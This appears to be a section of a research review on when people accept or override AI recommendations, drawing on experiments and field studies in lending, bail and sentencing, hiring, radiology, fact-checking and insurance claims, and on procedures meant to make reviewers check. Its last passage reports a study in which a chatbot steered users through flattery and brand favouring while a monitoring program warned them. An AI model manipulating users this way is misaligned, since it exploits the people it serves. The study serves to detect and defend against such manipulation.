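Suppose a system gives an applicant an 88% chance of repaying, and the explanation shows that it would have given her 92% if it had ignored her race. The lender in the earlier examples earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, so it needs a 90% chance of repayment to break even. The system recommends refusal because 88% is below that threshold.

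A reviewer might believe that the weight on race is a statistical mistake and that 92% is the better estimate. If she is right, approving the loan earns the lender $200 on average. This is an override for accuracy, and the lender can test her belief by checking how often such borrowers repay. Another reviewer might accept the 88% estimate but approve the same loan for fairness, because he thinks it is wrong to hold an applicant's race against her. He knows this override costs the lender $200 on average, and the lender can't use repayment records to judge whether he was right.

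The usual measures count either reviewer's override as underreliance if the system was right that the applicant would default. The extra overrides in Chan's experiment look like the second reviewer's, since people made them regardless of how accurate they thought the AI was.

The motive is less clear in an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, for 5 pence per right answer. Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Both kinds of highlights showed words a model had actually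 used, because the researchers had trained two models on different words and chosen biographies on which their predictions agreed.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. But they rejected right recommendations as well as wrong ones, and average accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no reliable difference. Across the two groups that saw highlights, people who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair. Those who thought it unfair were no better at spotting its mistakes.

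The choice of biographies helps explain why. The AI was right on eight of the 14, and all six of its mistakes followed stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. It also correctly labelled three women as teachers and three men as professors, so half of its 12 stereotypical answers were right. Someone who rejected all 12 and accepted the other two, which were both right, would score eight out of 14, the same as someone who accepted every recommendation. Distrusting stereotypical answers therefore could not improve accuracy unless people also read the biographies carefully.

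The overrides did change who was affected by the mistakes. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made the mistake less often for women and more often for men. Someone who cares about equal error rates could call this an improvement, although it did not come from catching more of the AI's errors.

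Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. People who saw them considered the AI fairer, and the gap between women and men widened. Yet the recommendations were identical, so the highlights were not evidence that the AI treated women and men equally. A lender's reviewer could be misled in the same way if the system never used an applicant's gender but relied on details that closely tracked it. The explanation would seem unobjectionable no matter how unequal the results were.

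### The reason for a two-year gap

Chan's other experiment removed the conflict between fairness and money. Participants predicted whether a past loan applicant had repaid, and earned more if they were right. An AI had labelled the applicant as high risk. The applicant had been out of work for two years, which may have been the main reason for the label. Participants stated how much they would pay to see a one-line explanation naming the main reason. The pricing method gave them an incentive to answer truthfully.

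Participants then received a free private note saying that the applicant had spent the two-year gap in full-time professional training. In the records used to train the model, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job, so the model could have wrongly treated this gap as a sign of job loss. After reading the note, participants stated again how much they would pay for the explanation.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the employment gap is the main reason for half of all high-risk labels, and the chances of default are as follows:

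| Main reason for the label | Default, cause of gap unknown | Default, applicant was in training |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 70% | 20% |
| Something else | 70% | 70% |

Before reading the note, a participant should predict default whatever the main reason was, so the explanation can't improve on her 70% chance of being right. After she reads the note, the average default risk is 45%. Without the explanation, her best guess is that the applicant repaid, which has a 55% chance of being right. With it, she can predict repayment if the gap was the main reason and default otherwise, and be right 75% of the time on average. The explanation now adds 20 percentage points, which would be worth 20 cents if a right answer earned $1.

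Participants instead lowered the amount they would pay by 25.6%. Someone who learns that the gap was harmless still doesn't know whether the AI held it against the applicant, but participants may have felt that the note had settled the question of the gap. Chan attributes the drop to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not think ahead to what they would do after each possible answer.

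Chan's registration for this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), describes brief guidance covering both the case in which the gap was the main reason and the case in which it was not. With this guidance, people were willing to pay 23.7% more after they read the note.

Everyone stated a price before the note and again after it, so part of the fall in price could have come from being asked twice. But this can't explain the difference between people with and without guidance, because both groups answered in the same order and Chan assigned the guidance at random. A more serious concern is that the guidance may have made participants think they were supposed to value the explanation. Even so, the result suggests that people can learn fairly quickly when an explanation would be useful.

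The loan reviewer who phoned an applicant's employer and learned that his contract ends in two months faces the same problem. Her discovery undermines a recommendation to approve the loan if it was based mainly on his salary, but the recommendation may still be sound if it was based mainly on his large savings. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information that only they had. Chan's participants made a different mistake. They wanted the AI's reasons less once they had information it lacked.

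### Avoidance, effort and indifference

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, distinguish people who avoid an explanation from people who are indifferent to it. Drawing on work by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, they argue that people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. A person may therefore avoid an explanation because she expects it to make her feel bad, or be indifferent to it because she expects it to make no difference.

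Indifference to explanations can be reasonable, because under the acceptance rule a reviewer gains nothing from an explanation that could not change her decision, and even a short one takes some effort to read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. Reading only the surprising ones saves time, but it can miss errors that the reviewer shares with the system. In the earlier example of 100 loan files, she and the system made the same mistake on eight, and those recommendations would not have surprised her.

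Wilful ignorance means avoiding information to have an excuse for acting selfishly. Researchers usually study it with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. A player chooses between $6 and $5 for herself without knowing which choice is better for another person, and can find out by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of players in the original experiment did not click, and that the share across 14 published articles was 45%.

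But not clicking is weak evidence that people want an excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a version of the game in which the decision-maker's money went to a third person. Decision-makers couldn't gain by choosing selfishly, so they didn't need an excuse, yet many still avoided the information. They estimated that concern for one's image accounted for at most 19% to 34% of avoidance in the original game. The rest could have come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between other people's interests.

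tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated some of these motives by giving the same people three kinds of decision.

| Decision | Chose not to know |
|---|---|
| Between their own money and a charity's | 22.5% |
| Between two charities, with a conflict between efficiency and fairness | 20.4% |
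| Between two charities, with no conflict | 13.5% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but people were clearly more likely to look when there was no conflict. Some people therefore seem to avoid information because it could force them into a difficult choice, even when they have no money at stake. Others didn't look in any of the three situations, and they made up a third of those who chose not to look when their own money was at stake.

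Chan's experiments can be interpreted in the same way. People with the repayment bonus avoided the explanation more often than people on fixed pay, and the difference nearly disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender. This is good evidence that some people with the bonus were wilfully ignorant. But the difference was 8.8 points, only about a sixth of the 54% who avoided the explanation. Some of the others may also have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable fact, including people on fixed pay, who still had to weigh repayment against fairness. Many were probably saving effort or saw no use for the explanation. The employment-gap experiment shows that people can misjudge how useful an explanation is, since they offered less for one when it had become more useful.

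These motives need different remedies. Guidance like Chan's could help a reviewer who doesn't see how an explanation relates to what she knows. Showing explanations automatically could help an inattentive one. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. Automatic explanations would also reach reviewers who would rather not know, though written explanations can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations.

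A lender can check whether its system treats applicants fairly without relying on reviewers to open the explanation for each loan. Altiorem suggests giving auditors access, and Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers how fairly the system treats different groups. A reviewer can't learn this from the explanation for a single loan. For example, the system might wrongly refuse 5% of the men who would have repaid and 12% of the women who would have. To measure these mistaken refusals, the lender would have to find out whether some of the applicants it would normally refuse go on to repay.

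## How lenders, recruiters, judges and claims reviewers use recommendations at work

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answer to every case, but a lender often never learns it. If a reviewer approves a loan against the system's advice, the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but if she refuses a loan the system recommended, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Employers have the same problem with candidates they turn down, and courts have it with defendants they keep in jail until trial.

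*Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines how commercial loan officers change the risk rating that a scorecard gives each borrower, on a scale from 1 to 15, but not whether the loans defaulted, partly because the data were limited. For people who failed to get a mortgage, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit records of later defaults on other debts, such as car loans, as a substitute outcome. Among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on other debts closely tracked defaults on the mortgage. The paper also reports that credit scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants, so a reviewer may have more to add on those files if she can find information that the score lacks.

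### How random assignment reveals missing outcomes

Suppose a lender randomly assigns each reviewer 1,000 files, and the system recommends approving 800 of them. One reviewer, Maria, refuses 100 of those 800 and approves 100 that the system recommended refusing.

| Recommendation | Maria's decision | Files | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 700 | 63 |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | Unknown |
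| Refuse | Approve | 100 | 25 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 100 | Unknown |

Maria approves 800 loans, and 88 of them default. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would also have approved 800 loans, with 63 defaults plus any among the 100 applicants she refused against the recommendation. Her overrides prevented a net 75 defaults if all 100 would have defaulted, and caused a net 25 if none would have.

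Her colleague Paul accepts every recommendation, and 80 of his 800 borrowers default. Because the lender assigned the files at random, Maria's 800 recommended approvals should also include about 80 people who would default. She approved 63 of those 80, so about 17 of the 100 applicants she refused would have defaulted. She replaced 100 applicants who had a 17% risk of default with 100 who had a 25% risk, which led to eight more defaults. If a default loses $9,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, her overrides cost the lender $80,000.

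Maria did spot some risky applicants. Those she refused were almost twice as likely to default as the 700 she approved on the system's advice. She lost money because the people she approved against its advice were even riskier than those she refused.

A real comparison needs far more files, since chance alone could easily change Paul's 80 defaults by ten or more. It also needs a reviewer who, like Paul, approves every recommended applicant, or a way to estimate the default rate such a reviewer would have. If reviewers who approve 80% of the recommended applicants see 8% of them default, and reviewers who approve 90% see 9% default, extending a straight line through these figures gives an estimate of 10% for someone who approves them all. The method fails if the lender sends the hardest files to its most experienced staff, because the reviewers are then judging different kinds of applicants.

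### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial. The law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

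An algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of the defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who released fewer people might have fewer failures without being better at predicting them.

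Judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random, though the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%.

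Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on assumptions about the detained defendants.

The researchers estimated that if judges had released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. That estimate is uncertain, and the true rate could be as high as 20%, but it provides little evidence that judges were detaining the right people.

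The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants with similar risk scores, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, although that arrest was almost irrelevant to the next defendant's risk.

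These differences lasted, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases, after adjusting for chance. A lender that assigned files at random and kept records for long enough might therefore be able to identify reviewers whose overrides help. If loan reviewers resemble these judges, years of experience would not identify them. The only background characteristic that clearly predicted worse performance among the judges was having worked in law enforcement.

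Bail judges may have had less chance to improve on the algorithm than loan reviewers, who can phone an employer or ask for another document. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame predicted. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright argues that this happens because recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

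Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. The judges probably hadn't learned anything new about the algorithm's accuracy, so fear of being blamed for overriding it is a better explanation. This suggests that if a lender scrutinized individual defaults more closely, loan officers might follow recommendations more often without making better decisions.

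### Judges with other aims

Bail judges are supposed to predict one thing, but judges who sentence people after a conviction also consider what the person deserves, so they may override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent offences, a low score led to a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison.

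The researchers compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly identical in risk, but only those below the cutoff received the lenient recommendation. Those people were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, although they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

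Overall, the scores did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. If we counted every lenient override as underreliance, we would be treating a disagreement about punishment as a prediction error. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strictly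 following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

Discretion can also disadvantage people unfairly. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges were more likely to reject recommended alternatives to incarceration when the defendant was Black. Black defendants' jail terms were also a month longer on average than those of similar defendants. A court's overall override rate would not show either disparity.

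### Loan officers with the final say

Field experiments in lending suggest that officers can improve on a system's recommendations. Costello, Down and Mehta worked with 428 lenders that relied heavily on a machine-generated credit score, and let a randomly chosen group adjust it using their own judgement. According to *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation about automated car lending, this discretion brought a small improvement. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* found that giving a human banker at a savings bank the final say did not worsen the AI's investment advice, although the researchers had worried that it might.

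*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another field experiment, in which people evaluated loans with help from an accurate algorithm. Lu describes the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The evaluators' gains came from a few cases in which they corrected the algorithm's mistakes, while those who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Showing evaluators the main factors behind a recommendation made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent.

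Most of the useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another or didn't fit the case. For example, the system might recommend approving a loan even though most of the factors it lists count against the applicant. Kim and colleagues' lay participants usually accepted wrong answers despite such contradictions, but loan evaluators may have noticed the contradictions more often because they knew what the factors meant. Lu reports that the corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

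In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. The combination also reduced gender bias. The explanation may have been more useful to evaluators who had other facts to compare it with.

### What made overrides profitable

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that officers at a lending company in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. The company had let its AI decide alone, then gave the decision back to loan officers, partly to reach clients whose prospects were harder to judge from data. The AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and officers could change any of these.

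| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount approved (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The officers' decisions earned about 1,044 yuan more per loan than the AI's, and were more profitable on 57% of loans. But the AI's profit is hypothetical. The researchers had to assume that borrowers would have been about as likely to default on the AI's terms, even though those included a higher interest rate and a shorter loan, and that people would have borrowed less if the company had offered less. Officers approved larger amounts, so some of the extra profit may have come from lending more money.

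The sample also contains only approved loans, so it leaves out applicants whom the AI would have approved but officers refused. The average gain therefore can't show whether officers' overrides were profitable overall.

Loan officers made better decisions when they used facts that are hard to put in a database. In one case, an officer noted that a client's son was willing to share the interest payments. Family support was associated with additional profit of 0.46% of the loan amount, and an explanation for an odd cash flow or a lawsuit was associated with 0.44%.

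Personal ties had a larger effect in the other direction. When the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, the value of the officer's changes fell by about 1.0% of the loan amount, or about 1,600 yuan on an average loan. That is more than the average gain from having an officer decide. Officers also did worse when they lagged behind their colleagues in approvals, which the company displayed in real time on a large screen. The drop was largest, about 1.5% of the loan amount, for borrowers who also had loans from other institutions. The researchers consider the AI better than people at judging such borrowers, and interpret this result as algorithm aversion.

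Officers also seem to have added less value when they were tired. Their decisions were worth about 0.2% less in the busiest hours of the day and 0.4% less around national holidays. These differences are small, and officers may have handled different kinds of loans at those times.

In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. The loss associated with hometown ties then fell from about 1.6% of the loan amount to 0.3%. Before the change, officers had done no worse than usual in the busiest hours, but afterwards their decisions in those hours were worth 0.6% less. Other things may have changed in the same months, but the result fits the idea that accountability can curb favouritism while making tired people less willing to accept good advice.

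Pay can distort how loan officers use their discretion. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) describes an experiment in which a bank switched some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. They also used their own judgement more when approving loans, but their risk assessments did not predict which borrowers would default. When an officer paid this way overrides a recommendation, the override is weak evidence that the officer has information the system lacks.

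### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or answering calls. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they wanted. Because half the workers left within about three months, often after weeks of paid training, the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

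Introducing the test made hires stay about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information. The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant over the eight remaining greens counts as eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 30 exceptions (3 × 10), so the manager's exception rate is 8/30, or 27%.

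The average exception rate was 22%, but it varied a good deal among the 445 managers in the data. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less in places where managers made more exceptions. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who overruled it more often should have made better hires.

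The companies did not assign applicants to managers at random, so managers who made more exceptions may have had weaker green applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer.

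The data also didn't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the six companies that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, which might have been a reasonable trade. However, the jobs were simple, people did them alone, and the managers rarely supervised the people they hired. A manager choosing someone for a complicated job in her own team may know much more that a test would miss.

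### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The bail and hiring results suggest that professionals often override recommendations too much, or in the wrong cases. They can't show exactly what went wrong in each person's reasoning, because nobody recorded what the judge or manager would have decided without the recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected that information from 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

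The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They moved their own estimates towards the AI's, and became more accurate when it was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by six. The radiologist sees the shadow and should estimate the probability at

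$$\frac{6}{6+9} = 40\%.$$

The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 40%. If it has found nothing else, its report contains no new information, and she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as a second, independent sign, she multiplies the odds by six again and arrives at

$$\frac{36}{36+9} = 80\%.$$

She would now be confident that the patient has the condition, when the patient probably doesn't. The researchers show that giving the AI too little weight can't cause this kind of harm by itself. Someone who makes only that mistake still benefits from the AI, though less than she could. But counting shared evidence twice can leave someone worse off than if she had never seen the AI's estimate.

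A loan reviewer could make the same mistake. If she worries about an applicant's short work history and the system then recommends refusal, she may take the recommendation as an independent second opinion. But if the system used the same work history, its recommendation should add little to her confidence. In this case, telling her which facts the system used would help her more than telling her how accurate it is.

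### Fact-checkers who overrated their own knowledge

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. An AI gave the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, people using it did worse than the AI alone. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

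If the AI's probabilities are accurate, overriding it on ten of 100 such statements without any information the AI lacked would lower the expected number of correct answers from 95 to 86.

The researchers found that the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. Moehring said that the radiologists, by contrast, judged their own information about right, probably because they read X-rays all the time, but underrated the AI's. Training would therefore need to focus on the fact-checkers' own accuracy and, for radiologists, on the AI's.

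When the AI was confident, people put less effort into these statements but still gave their own view too much weight. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also put in less effort when they had a better system.

In both experiments, the best arrangement divided most cases between the AI and people. In the radiology experiment, most patients went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its estimate. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI handled the cases in which it was confident, and people judged the rest with its prediction on display. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report that once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. In lending, automating the confident cases would also remove the person who might notice a false document, so the lender would first need to know how often the system is wrong in those cases.

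### Insurance claims refused in seconds

The best-known example of professionals who may have checked too little comes from health insurance. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal records from the US insurer Cigna. An automated system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the refusals. According to the records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI.

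At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Reading each patient's file for only two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours. The average is strong evidence that doctors did not review most of these claims individually, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the system only compared two codes with a list, most of its matches may have been accurate, and the mistakes may have been in the list or in the codes the patient's doctor entered.

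Claims about accuracy in this area come mainly from plaintiffs. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of people insured by UnitedHealth alleged that the company used an algorithm to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay, and that the algorithm was wrong about 90% of the time. They based that figure on how often patients won their appeals, and alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions.

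Even if both figures are right, they don't establish a 90% error rate. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal, and 18 win. We would know that 18 refusals were wrong and two were right, but not how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, although many people with strong cases may be too ill to try.

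In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota allowed the families' contract claims to go ahead and dismissed others. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the algorithm worked or how often it was wrong.

### What a low override rate can mean

A reviewer who rarely overrides may be rubber-stamping, which means approving whatever the system recommends without checking it. She may also have a very good system. Suppose the system is right on 950 files out of 1,000, and compare three reviewers:

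| Reviewer | Overrides | Correct overrides | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 1 | 932 |
| Overrides after finding an error | 20 | 15 | 960 |

Two of these reviewers each override 2% of recommendations, but one does better than the system and the other does worse. The accurate bail judges also overrode them about as often as the inaccurate ones.

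A lender could also look at which recommendations reviewers override. If the system's refusals are wrong far more often than its approvals, as in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a careful reviewer should override refusals more often. But this pattern doesn't prove that reviewers check carefully. Bail judges overrode recommendations to detain more than four times as often as recommendations to release, perhaps because they preferred to release people, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm.

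Decision times are better evidence of whether anyone checked. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation in five seconds has not compared the form with the bank statements, though under the acceptance rule she may have been right not to. Suppose a ten-minute check catches half of the errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, she finds one error in every 40 files, or less than seven hours of checking. If 0.1% are wrong, she finds one in every 2,000 files, or about 333 hours. Accepting in seconds could be careless at a 5% error rate but sensible at 0.1%.

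A change in the override rate can be ambiguous too. If the rate falls after an upgrade, the system may be making fewer mistakes, reviewers may have stopped looking for them, or the system may now give written reasons, which made MIT Solve's evaluators more likely to follow advice to reject.

The lender also cannot cite its reviewers' 98% agreement with the system as evidence of its accuracy, because reviewers who accept every recommendation would agree just as often with a much less accurate system.

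## Procedures and legal rules meant to make people check

Decision times and override rates can suggest that reviewers aren't checking, but measuring them doesn't make anyone check. A lender could instead change the steps of the work, for example by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think about a case before accepting advice on it.

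### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these procedures on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in three-quarters of the pictures. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

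| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The procedures more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, a gain of 19 points there should have added almost five points overall. It added one, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the procedures reduced reliance on correct advice. If the AI is right with probability $q$, such a trade improves accuracy when

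$$19\,(1-q) > 5\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q < 79\%.$$

This figure is rough because it comes from rounded averages. But with a system that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points.

The three procedures had similar effects, and they were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a lender that let reviewers choose their favourite procedure might get the least effective one.

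Vasconcelos and colleagues view these procedures as ways of changing how much effort people save by accepting advice without checking it. If the loan reviewer has to decide first, she has already spent ten minutes on the bank statements when the recommendation appears, so she saves no time by accepting it blindly. A 30-second wait takes much less time, about 25 minutes a day for 50 files, but she can wait without checking the file.

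### Later tests of deciding first

Two later studies compared judgements made before and after people saw advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to think aloud while they made diagnoses. Physicians who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it together with the clinical information, and then those who had no advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice examined the information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

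*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on simulated legal decisions. When the AI was wrong, people's verdicts before seeing its assessment were more accurate than other people's verdicts after seeing it. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the first experiment, but not reliably in the larger second one. The comparison shows that wrong advice pulls people's judgement towards it, but it doesn't show that deciding first protects the final verdict, because the more accurate verdicts came before people had seen any advice.

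Making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation does not always prevent people from being swayed by it. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, all participants decided first, but they still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning.

People may also dislike having to answer first. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to recommend exercises. Some groups saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than a likely alternative. In one group, this alternative was the participant's own first answer. In another, the system predicted what a typical person would choose and showed the comparison straight away. The two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or in how much they learned, but people who had to answer first felt less competent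 and less in control.

Senior staff may object most to getting advice after they have made a judgement. *The Devil's Advocate*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, argues that this order encourages an explicit comparison between the advice and the judgement, which can threaten experts whose standing depends on deciding for themselves.

For a lender, the main obstacle is time. If an independent judgement takes ten minutes, 50 files take eight hours and 20 minutes, and the system saves the reviewer no work. She can avoid that work by entering a guess, because the procedure lets her click an answer without reading the statements.

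A recorded first answer also shows the lender where the reviewer and the system disagree. In the earlier example of 100 files, they disagreed on 36, and the lender could send only those to a senior colleague. If the colleague settled all 36 correctly, 92 final decisions would be right, compared with 76 for the reviewer alone. The other eight would still be wrong, because the reviewer and the system had made the same mistake.

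### Warnings and flags

Reading a warning takes less effort from the reviewer than making an extra decision. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them with techniques such as flattery and favouring a brand. A second program monitored the conversation and could display a warning while people read the chatbot's message. People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time with one.

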